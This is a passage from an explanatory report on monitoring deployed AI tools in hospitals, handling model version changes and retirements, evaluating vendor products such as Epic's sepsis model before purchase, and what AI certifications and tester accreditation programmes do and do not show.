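- the person or program that made the request
- the patient
- the prompt and the two reports
- any intermediate steps
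- the summary and interval that the clinician saw
- what happened to the patient afterwards
- the clinician's comments

Staff can add the last two later, since an outcome may take months to appear.

An investigator needs the prompt and version to reconstruct the tool as it was on the day it failed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many organisations have this information scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads.

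Logs also create a privacy risk because they hold patients' details and a trace of each clinician's behaviour. MedLog can store a pointer to a report in the patient's record instead of a copy. The number of records can also be a difficulty. An intensive care unit in Bern produced 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days. Noori and colleagues suggest logging in full detail during a pilot and after a major update, and afterwards logging a sample or only the riskier cases.

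### Which signals reveal harm

As in testing before release, reviewers need a random sample of outputs to estimate the failure rate. They also need a separate, targeted sample, such as every "no surveillance" recommendation, to find the failures that matter most. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends frequent automated screening, including by LLM judges, with people reading the flagged cases.

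| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Drafts that clinicians reject | Clinicians who trust the tool too much stop rejecting drafts |
| Corrections | Which facts the model gets wrong | Some edits only change the style |
| Complaints and near-miss reports | Failures that nobody thought to test | People report only what they notice |
| Drift in inputs | New report formats or kinds of patient | Inputs can change without affecting accuracy |
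| Outcomes | Missed appointments and late cancers | They may arrive years later |
| Fixed test cases, rerun regularly | A changed model, prompt or connection | The cases don't change when the patients do |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says complaints and serious events are unlikely to be enough for monitoring by themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds IT support requests and the time clinicians spend on each output as signals to track. It recommends reviewing the signals on a schedule and after any incident, sudden shift or software update.

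Few sources say how large a change should cause concern. For LLM judges, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests an alert when results on fixed cases move more than 5% from their baseline, and a formal review when people override more than 15% of outputs. The illustrative criteria for the colonoscopy tool allow a wrong interval for at most 5.5% of patients, so errors could rise to more than double that limit before overrides reached 15% and triggered a review.

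An override doesn't prove that the application was wrong. In a MedLog pilot at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model warned clinicians when patients with tetanus were getting worse. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of a decline to the most severe stage. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of overrides against what happened next.

Overall accuracy can fail to reveal drift in a small group. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, logged the output of a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would be absent on average, but 58.5% were. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening visits and 5.9% of the rest, so the mix of patients was different. Evening visits were only 0.07% of all predictions, so their errors would hardly have changed an overall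 accuracy figure.

### How quickly a weekly sample detects a change

Suppose reviewers read 200 randomly chosen outputs a week and the application normally fails in 1% of cases. They will find two failures a week on average, and sometimes three or four by chance. If they set an alarm to sound at six or more failures in a week, chance alone will trigger it about once in 60 weeks. If the failure rate then doubles to 2%, the chance of the alarm sounding in a given week rises only to about 21%, so it takes about five weeks on average to sound. An application that handles 2,000 cases a week would produce nearly 200 failures in that time, half of them due to the higher failure rate.

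A lower threshold catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms. Reviewers can do better with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which carries evidence over from week to week. In one version, they subtract three from each week's number of failures, add the result to a running total that never drops below zero, and raise the alarm when the total reaches four.

| What reviewers count | Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
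|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, normally 1 in 100 | Five in a week | 19 weeks | 3 weeks |
| All failures, normally 1 in 100 | Six in a week | About 60 weeks | 5 weeks |
| All failures, normally 1 in 100 | Running total reaches four | Over 80 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Severe failures, normally 1 in 1,000 | Two in a week | 57 weeks | 16 weeks |

The last row shows why sampling works badly for rare, severe failures. In the 16 weeks before the alarm, an application with 2,000 cases a week would produce about 65 severe failures. So a hospital should investigate every severe failure as soon as someone finds it, without waiting for a rate to rise. It can also check every output with ordinary code, for instance by comparing polyp counts, and focus human review on patients for whom an error could be severe, such as those with three or more adenomas.

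Alarms need interpretation too. The Bern unit used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to track the gap in its model's accuracy between men and women. In February 2026 the sum briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning limit of 0.225. Noori and colleagues think the spike was probably due to the small number of patients in each period.

### Two faults in a Swiss intensive care unit

The Bern model, BEACON, warns doctors of circulatory and respiratory failure. Soon after the pilot began, clinicians reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the logs, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. Patients who later deteriorated set off alarms in that hour at about the same rate as those who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to help doctors identify who would deteriorate.

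The hospital contained the problem by no longer sending physicians alerts from the first hour. This created a new hazard, because physicians would not receive correct early warnings either. The risk is easier to accept because they already watch new patients closely.

Bedside staff had not noticed the second fault. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, BEACON's average risk score was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. The score could therefore fall simply because nobody had ordered a test, and a doctor could easily read the fall as an improvement in the patient.

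BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their evaluation excluded the moments when measurements were missing, which is when the problem arises. Noori and colleagues do not describe any patient harmed by either fault. The case still shows the risk of relying on user reports, which revealed the excess alarms but not the missing ones.

### From first report to hazard table

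An error that has already reached patients calls for more steps. Suppose a clinician discovers that the colonoscopy tool told a patient with three small adenomas to return in seven to ten years.

The hospital's first job is to contain the problem, even if no one knows the cause yet. It can switch the tool off or return every draft to full review. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform where a model that breaches a limit goes into silent mode for rechecking. If that doesn't resolve the problem, staff roll back to an earlier version.

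Rolling back means restoring the last combination of model, prompt and rules that passed its tests, and it works only if that combination still runs. *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, describes a document-reading application whose main model had failed. The software switched to two backup models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, but got "not found" errors from both. Google had shut them down on 1 June, after announcing the date in February. A hospital needs to test its fallback regularly and track when the fallback model will be retired.

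Next, without waiting for a full explanation, the hospital should search its logs for every patient the same version handled, recheck their reports, and contact those who have the wrong interval. It should also alert clinicians still using the tool, as well as the vendor and the model developer if their parts may be at fault. The law may also require a report to a regulator.

To find the cause, engineers rerun the logged reports with the logged prompt and model version, several times if the answers vary. They might learn that the laboratory had begun to list two specimens on one line and the model was counting them as one. The hospital would add this cause to its hazard table, have code flag reports in the new format, and put several such reports into its permanent test set. It would also need to ask why the clinician who confirmed the interval missed the error, because correcting the count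 would not fix the clinician's check.

### Fixed versions, redirects and retirement dates

Sometimes the model developer makes the change. A builder can usually request either a fixed version of a model or an alias such as "latest", which the developer moves to each new release. Google advises using a specific stable model for most live applications and notes that stable models "usually don't change".

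The model behind a fixed name can change. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it answered all requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An application could therefore switch models without any change to its code. Google published notes on the change, but a deployer that didn't read them would have had no warning.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, by contrast, states that requests to a retired model fail. This interrupts the service, but staff notice it. For a colonoscopy tool, a failed request is safer than a redirect to an untested model, provided clinicians can still set intervals by hand.

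OpenAI also cuts off access when it retires a model, and it promises the longest notice of the three. One Google change in the table comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Developer | Stated minimum notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: announced 30 September 2026, retired 30 November (61 days) |
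| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 (six months); GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 (three months) |
| Google | Two weeks for previews and for moving the "latest" alias | Gemini 2.5 Pro: announced 2 November 2026, redirected from 1 December (29 days) |

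OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is shorter than its own general minimum. Retirement dates can also depend on where a customer gets the model. Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates, while some cloud companies set their own, as Amazon does for its Bedrock service. Changi General Hospital uses its model through a government platform, so it would have to ask which dates apply.

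Law Zava (2026) argues in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that a buyer can know when a model will be retired without knowing whether its replacement works, which is why some contracts also include time to test it. A hospital with 200 colonoscopy patients a week would need three of the roughly nine weeks' notice Anthropic gives just to collect 600 new cases. Experts would then have to mark those cases, and the team would have to fix and retest whatever failed.

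The team may also be unable to keep everything else the same. Newer Claude models reject custom values for temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 it will no longer let existing customers start new self-service fine-tuning jobs. A deployer that relies on a fine-tuned OpenAI model may have to rebuild its application another way. The London team runs Phi-4 on its own servers, so it faces no such deadline.

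### How behaviour changes between versions

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail on cases it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these cases negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The research goes back to 2021, when Yan and colleagues studied the problem in image recognition and Xie and colleagues studied it in language models. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues tried to reduce negative flips by training an adapter between versions. Negative flips still occur in models newer than the ones used in these studies.

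Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured the effect of changing model versions in four model families. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and they compared its grades with people's, keeping the prompts fixed. With one prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries. With a second, more structured prompt, the same move raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A builder therefore can't tell from results with someone else's prompt whether an update will help.

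Even a clear improvement introduced new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but with the first prompt it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. Random variation is unlikely to explain such shifts, since repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models changed overall agreement very little. Grading search results differs greatly from reading pathology reports, and rewriting the prompts for each new model might have prevented some of these errors. But the results apply directly to monitoring with LLM judges. If a team replaces its judge and its application's model at the same time, it can't tell which replacement changed the score.

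Sheng and Lu looked for signs that predict negative flips in six updates of small models with published weights. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming tasks, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. They also tried sending risky cases back to the old model. A deployer that rents its model usually can't see the internal data this requires, and the old model may soon be unavailable, so the deployer has to test both versions on its own cases while both still run.

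### Comparing two models on the same cases

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before switching. Suppose a hospital runs 500 old cases through its current model and the proposed replacement. Both models get the same 432 cases right and the same 20 wrong. The replacement corrects 30 of the current model's errors but gets 18 cases wrong that the current model got right. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 92.4%.

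McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 452 cases on which the models did equally well, because these don't favour either one. If the models were equally accurate, the other 48 should split about evenly. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

The p-value is about 0.08, meaning that two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The new model is probably better, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.3 percentage points worse to 5 points better.

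The test treats all errors alike, so a clinician still has to read the 18 new failures and rate their severity. For example, the 30 repaired errors might all have called patients back too early, while two of the new ones would tell patients with three adenomas to return in seven to ten years. The tool would then make fewer errors overall but be more dangerous. If the 500 cases are typical, two such failures among them would mean about 40 affected patients a year in a service that handles 10,000. The team should rerun the 18 cases several times and count a severe failure even if it appears only in some runs.

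If the severe failures remain, the hospital can change the prompt or add a rule, then rerun all 500 cases and confirm the result on new ones. It could also try another developer's model, or exclude the patients for whom the new model fails. A replacement that passes can go through silent running and a limited release while the old model is still available as a fallback. If nothing passes before the retirement date, clinicians will have to set the intervals by hand.

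## Evaluating an AI product before buying it

A hospital that builds its own application can compare two models on the same 500 cases and read every new failure, but one that buys a finished product may not know which model it uses. The vendor knows which tests the product failed and what earlier customers complained about. The model developer knows how it trained the model and when it plans to retire it, but may not have told the vendor.

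Vendors often fill this gap with a demonstration. Suppose a vendor shows a hospital 20 colonoscopy cases and its tool gets them all right. If the hospital had drawn those cases at random from its own records, it could be 95% confident that the tool fails in fewer than about 14% of cases. It can't draw even that conclusion from cases the vendor picked.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities who help buy or oversee technology. Sales representatives strongly influenced what employees believed about a product's benefits and risks, and vendors often left out basic information unless asked. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers.

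### From the need to the decision

A buyer can reduce the vendor's advantage by working in a fixed order.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | What a refusal may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the need | From the buyer's own staff: the task, the people affected, today's error rate and the acceptance criteria | The organisation can't yet tell a good product from a bad one |
| Request documents | Intended use, test results by group, model and version, subcontractors, known failures | The vendor hasn't tested, doesn't know or would rather not say |
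| Test on local data | A way to run the buyer's own cases through the version on sale | The vendor doubts that its results will carry over |
| Run a trial with an exit | Logs, notice of changes, export of data, the cost of stopping | The vendor relies on customers finding it hard to leave |
| Decide | Written answers to every open question | The vendor won't stand behind what its salesperson said |

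A buyer defines its need before meeting vendors because it may otherwise end up wanting whatever they demonstrate best. For a colonoscopy tool, the hospital would define the context of use and the acceptance criteria, as it would for a tool it built itself, and measure how often its clinicians currently book the wrong follow-up interval. It might find that most errors happen in the booking system, in which case it doesn't need AI.

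Existing purchasing forms rarely include questions about whether an AI product works. The cities' technology reviews commonly covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Johnson and colleagues explain that buyers of ordinary software tend to assume it does what its makers programmed it to do. That assumption fails for a model that learned its behaviour from data.

The vendor's statement of intended use should match the buyer's written need. A tool built for the American guidelines may be useless in London. Test results should cover the groups the buyer worries about, such as patients with four or more polyps. The list of subcontractors shows who else receives patients' data and who could change the product. Information about known failures is also useful. One vendor told a city where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the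 drones out of those places.

Vendors told cities that model weights, training data, accuracy by demographic group and basic performance figures were confidential. A vendor can have a good commercial reason to protect its weights, and a vendor that rents its model from another company may not have them. Accuracy figures by group would help competitors much less, so refusing to share them more likely means that nobody measured them or that the results were poor. The buyer can offer to read the results under a confidentiality agreement, and if the vendor still refuses, confidentiality probably wasn't the reason.

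A seller's refusal to answer a question matters most when the buyer can't get the answer another way. For example, a hospital can measure a product's accuracy for patients with many polyps itself, but it can't learn from testing which companies store its patients' reports.

Even a full answer from a vendor may not help a buyer who can't judge the results. A privacy specialist in one city asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions follow the real values, but could not tell which scores were acceptable. Vendors also tested on their own private data, so buyers could not compare results across vendors. A certificate may help with some of these problems, depending on what the certifier examined.

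### The Epic sepsis model

A widely used hospital product shows how far a vendor's figures can differ from local results. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

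Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their hospital. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 admissions with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts for 6,971 admissions, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

The model's AUC was 0.63, which Tech Brew (2021) misreported as being correct 63% of the time. At the alert threshold, the model classified about 80% of admissions correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

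University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the gap arose mainly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after clinicians had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients and hospitals.

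Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study's conclusions and said its model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians would otherwise have missed. The study did find 183 flagged patients who had not received antibiotics in time. This is a real potential benefit, but the model also raised about 33 false alarms for each of those patients. In later work, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

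Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the type of model, adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, which this time largely matched the study's results.

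Hospitals still needed their own alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The new model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition before the model could give them a usable score, and the AUC excludes them. All four health systems had retrained the model, so the study doesn't show how well it works without retraining.

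The evidence also needs to cover the version the buyer will use. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new model, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. A buyer who read the 2026 results and then switched on the 2018 model would be relying on evidence about a different version.

Other Epic models also did worse in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies and found that three models fell below the ranges Epic had reported. The original sepsis model averaged 0.65, far below Epic's range. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital averaged 0.70 against Epic's 0.73, a difference that would hardly change a purchase. A model that predicts deaths averaged 0.76 against 0.89, but two of its three studies covered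 only cancer patients. A fourth model, which warns that a patient is getting worse, nearly matched Epic's figure.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, and that it advises customers to validate models locally. Epic and its critics therefore agree that customers need to do this testing.

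### Testing on the buyer's own cases

A model can have the same error rates in two hospitals, and the vendor could report them to both, but the model can still be less useful where the disease is rarer. Suppose a sepsis model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients. In a hospital where 64 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it raises about 38 correct alerts and 112 false ones, so one alert in four is right. In a hospital where 18 in 1,000 have sepsis, it raises about 11 correct alerts and 118 false ones, so one in 12 is right.

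Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals based in Boston, tested Epic's revised sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained the model on patients from 2023 and then ran it silently on 198,494 visits in 2024. Separating the two periods matters because a model tested on the records it learned from will look better than it is.

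The same scores gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The mix of patients mattered more. Under the international definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so most were easy to rank below the sick patients. A hospital that wants alerts for inpatients would learn little from the higher figure.

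The result can also depend on what an evaluation counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so they may find that the product performs much worse than its headline figure suggests.

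A hospital buying a colonoscopy tool could prepare test cases as it would for an in-house tool, withhold the correct answers from the vendors and run the same cases through every competing product. A vendor whose tool already runs online would spend little on such a test, so a refusal is a strong warning sign. If the test requires weeks of work to connect the tool to hospital records, the vendor can reasonably ask for payment.

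### Keeping a way out

Buyers often have to commit before they can test a product. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use products that vendors kept behind a paywall. Employees in several cities regretted the terms once harms appeared, and contracts were often not renegotiated. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

A trial should have an end date, a known cost of stopping and no automatic renewal. The vendor should keep the version fixed or announce changes, and hand over the logs so the buyer can count errors itself. One city that bought a gunshot detection system got no performance reports or advice on how to assess it, so its staff had to invent their own measures. Buyers can more easily ask for such data before the purchase, when the vendor still wants the sale.

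As in a staged release, the buyer has to keep its old process running. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both sepsis models without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals already relied on them to care for patients, so it was too late to see how staff would have managed without them.

The person who evaluates the product needs the power to reject it. In one city with a mandatory AI review, a vendor called basic performance information proprietary, and the data chief rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could not reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A buyer can also approve a product for a narrower use, for example only for patients with fewer than four polyps.

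### How many hospitals test locally

About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, according to a survey led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and published in January 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested locally for bias.

Newer figures are somewhat better. ONC, the US government's health technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. The share for bias rose from 44% to 57%. ONC also reports 82% for accuracy, but that figure includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 61%.

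*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey, 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. The two analyses probably handled missing answers differently. Nearly a third of hospitals with predictive models did not check most of them for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after release. Of these hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI in their record systems.

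Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and they may count a quick look at 50 records as an evaluation, just as they would a study of 198,494 visits. They also have much more to evaluate now. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year before.

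### Purchases that nobody reviews

Careful evaluation does nothing for a product that never reaches an evaluator. In a formal city purchase, officials publish a request, score the proposals and negotiate a contract. Johnson and colleagues found several ways around this:

- Employees can buy cheap subscriptions with a city payment card, or sign up for free tools.
- A company can donate its product, as Palantir did with predictive policing software in New Orleans.
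- A city can join another government's contract, often without negotiating terms of its own.
- A vendor can add AI features to software the city already uses.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI through these routes. Nineteen interviews can't establish what share arrives this way, and the sample leaned towards large cities, but the routes are easy to recognise elsewhere.

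Spending limits exist because officials use price as a rough measure of risk, but price is not a reliable guide to the risk of an AI product. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might then have used it to improve its models. AI features added to existing software are even harder to control. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others struggled to switch off AI features in software they needed.

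Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. Before acquiring a tool, staff send a request to specialists, who assess its risks. This works best where every software request already goes through one system, which was uncommon. It makes sense to decide which tools to review by how they will be used, whatever their price. A free notetaker in a child protection interview needs more scrutiny than an expensive program that books meeting rooms. Employees will bypass a review that takes months, so low-risk tools need a quick answer.

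### What small buyers can share

Many organisations lack the staff for this work. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, and employees of smaller cities were less likely to know about existing guidance. ONC found that small, rural and independent hospitals adopt predictive AI less often, and that hospitals in larger groups are more likely to evaluate it.

Small buyers also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, and hiring an expert would not fix this. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, an average of 51 each. If a model detected 41 of 51 cases at one of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 68% and 89%.

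Sharing questions and guidance helps with both problems. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American local governments, publishes a fact sheet on which vendors describe the training data, the test conditions and results, and what they have done about fairness and reliability. Members can use the same questions and compare the answers. The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, has a guide to buying AI. IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for governments to buy AI and automated decision systems, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract.

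These tools give a small buyer questions to ask, but they don't require vendors to answer, and some vendors refused to fill in the fact sheet. A vendor can easily ignore one small city, but would find it harder to ignore fifty that all required the fact sheet before buying. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the items they found most important, which weakens that pressure.

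Buyers can also pool test results. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each analysed their own patients by the same method, then combined the results without sharing patient records. A group of small hospitals could do the same with a colonoscopy tool to reach the 600 cases that none of them could gather quickly alone.

Pooling has limits, because an average can hide a bad result at one site. Patel and colleagues list AUCs for the original sepsis model at nine hospitals, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model tended to do worse where patients were sicker, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Each buyer would still need to check briefly that its reports and patients resemble those in the shared test and that the alert threshold suits them. A small clinic can do this with a few dozen cases and an afternoon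 of one doctor's time. If it can't, it has good reason to wait until a similar hospital has published results.

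## Independent testing and certification

A small clinic that can't test a product itself may look for a certificate instead. How much the clinic can learn from it depends on what the certifier examined.

| Kind of attestation | What the outsider examines | Who does it | How long it holds | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate (ISO/IEC 42001) | An organisation's policies, responsibilities and records for AI | A certification body | Usually three years, with yearly checks | The error rate of any application |
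| Product test or certificate | One version of an application, against stated tests | A testing firm or certification body | In substance, until the application changes | Other versions, other uses and risks outside the tests |
| Tester accreditation | A testing firm's skills, record and capacity | An accreditation body or programme | 12 months in Singapore's programme | Whether an application the firm tested is safe |
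| Audit required by law | Whatever the law names, such as hiring rates by sex and race | An auditor who meets the law's definition | One year under New York City's law | Anything the law leaves out |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) summarises it as requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving such a system. An auditor reads the organisation's documents and checks whether staff follow them, for example whether anyone assesses risks before a release and who must approve a change of model. The certificate states a scope, which may exclude the product the buyer wants.

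The certificate is not direct evidence of an application's error rate. Suppose two vendors of colonoscopy tools both hold it. The first vendor's tool recommends too long an interval for 1 patient in 200, and the second vendor's tool does so for 1 in 20. Each vendor has set a limit, measured its errors against it and recorded a manager's approval. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so an auditor could properly certify both. The certificate does suggest that each vendor has its error rate on file, so a buyer has good reason to ask for it.

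National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. It granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the British Standards Institution (BSI), which announced the decision on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). UKAS had earlier listed seven certification bodies, including BSI, as close to accreditation and said 12 more were applying. UKAS therefore examines BSI and BSI examines the vendor, but only the vendor examines the tool and counts its wrong intervals.

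BSI (2026) wrote in an April press release about a newly certified customer that only a small number of organisations had obtained the certificate. BSI has an interest in making the certificate sound exclusive, but if the remark is accurate, the lack of one is not yet much reason to doubt a vendor.

### Certificates for a product

A product certificate comes closer to what the clinic wants, because the certifier examines the application itself. Few such schemes exist, and most are new. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026), published in October, describes BSI's schemes for product risk management, the performance of language models and high-risk biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces. BSI had already obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch national body to assess these biometric systems under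 the European Union's AI Act (BSI, 2026). In Germany, a group that includes PwC and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS is developing a voluntary quality standard for lower-risk AI, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*.

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, introduced in 2025. An auditor reviews the vendor's controls in areas such as security, safety and reliability. Testers also try to make the agent fail, and they repeat these tests at least every three months during the certificate's one-year term. Like other adversarial tests, they are better at exposing faults than at measuring how often the agent fails in ordinary work.

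The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, owns the AIUC-1 standard and also sells insurance against failures by AI agents. It gains when more vendors want the certificate and when certified vendors buy its insurance. An insurer also has a reason to be strict, since it pays when a certified agent causes a loss. That reason is weaker if another insurer covers most of the loss, and it applies only to harm that somebody claims for. For example, a patient whose colonoscopy comes four years late may never file a claim because they may never learn that a tool chose the date.

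Whoever issues a product certificate, the buyer needs to know which version the certifier tested, on how many cases and against what pass mark.

### Singapore's route to accredited testers

Singapore's 2025 pilot became a standing sandbox in July of that year. By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 12 countries or territories, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The sandbox covers technical tests of the application and excludes the organisation's procedures, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit mainly examines those procedures.

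Testing in the sandbox can take up to three months and ends with a published case study. The results stay with the deployer and the tester. AI Verify Foundation and IMDA pass them to a regulator only if a participant asks, and participants can decline any involvement by regulators. AI Verify Foundation says that taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval. A vendor that advertises taking part is therefore telling buyers that a test took place, and buyers still have to ask for the results.

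EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports the foundation's view that capable AI testing firms are hard to identify because nobody has clearly defined what qualifies a firm to do the work. On 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital minister announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the foundation runs. The programme was due by the end of September but launched on 14 October. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Asenion had shown interest in May but was not among them.

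To accredit AI testing firms, the AI Verify Foundation assesses their technical skill, track record, capacity and finances (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). It judges technical skill by comparing the services a firm offers with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also requires firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, which has nothing to do with how well they test. The programme charges no fees, and firms have to renew their accreditation after 12 months.

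Accreditation applies only to specific kinds of testing. A firm with a good record of testing customer service chatbots may have no experience with pathology reports, so a hospital would have to check which services the foundation had assessed. The foundation warns that accreditation doesn't certify any AI system as safe. It says that differences between deployments, links to other companies' systems and later changes may need separate attention. The buyer remains responsible for accepting the risk.

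### Britain's plan to build a profession

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), found that the quality of AI assurance on sale was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Assurance firms also had trouble finding qualified staff and getting information from the companies they assessed.

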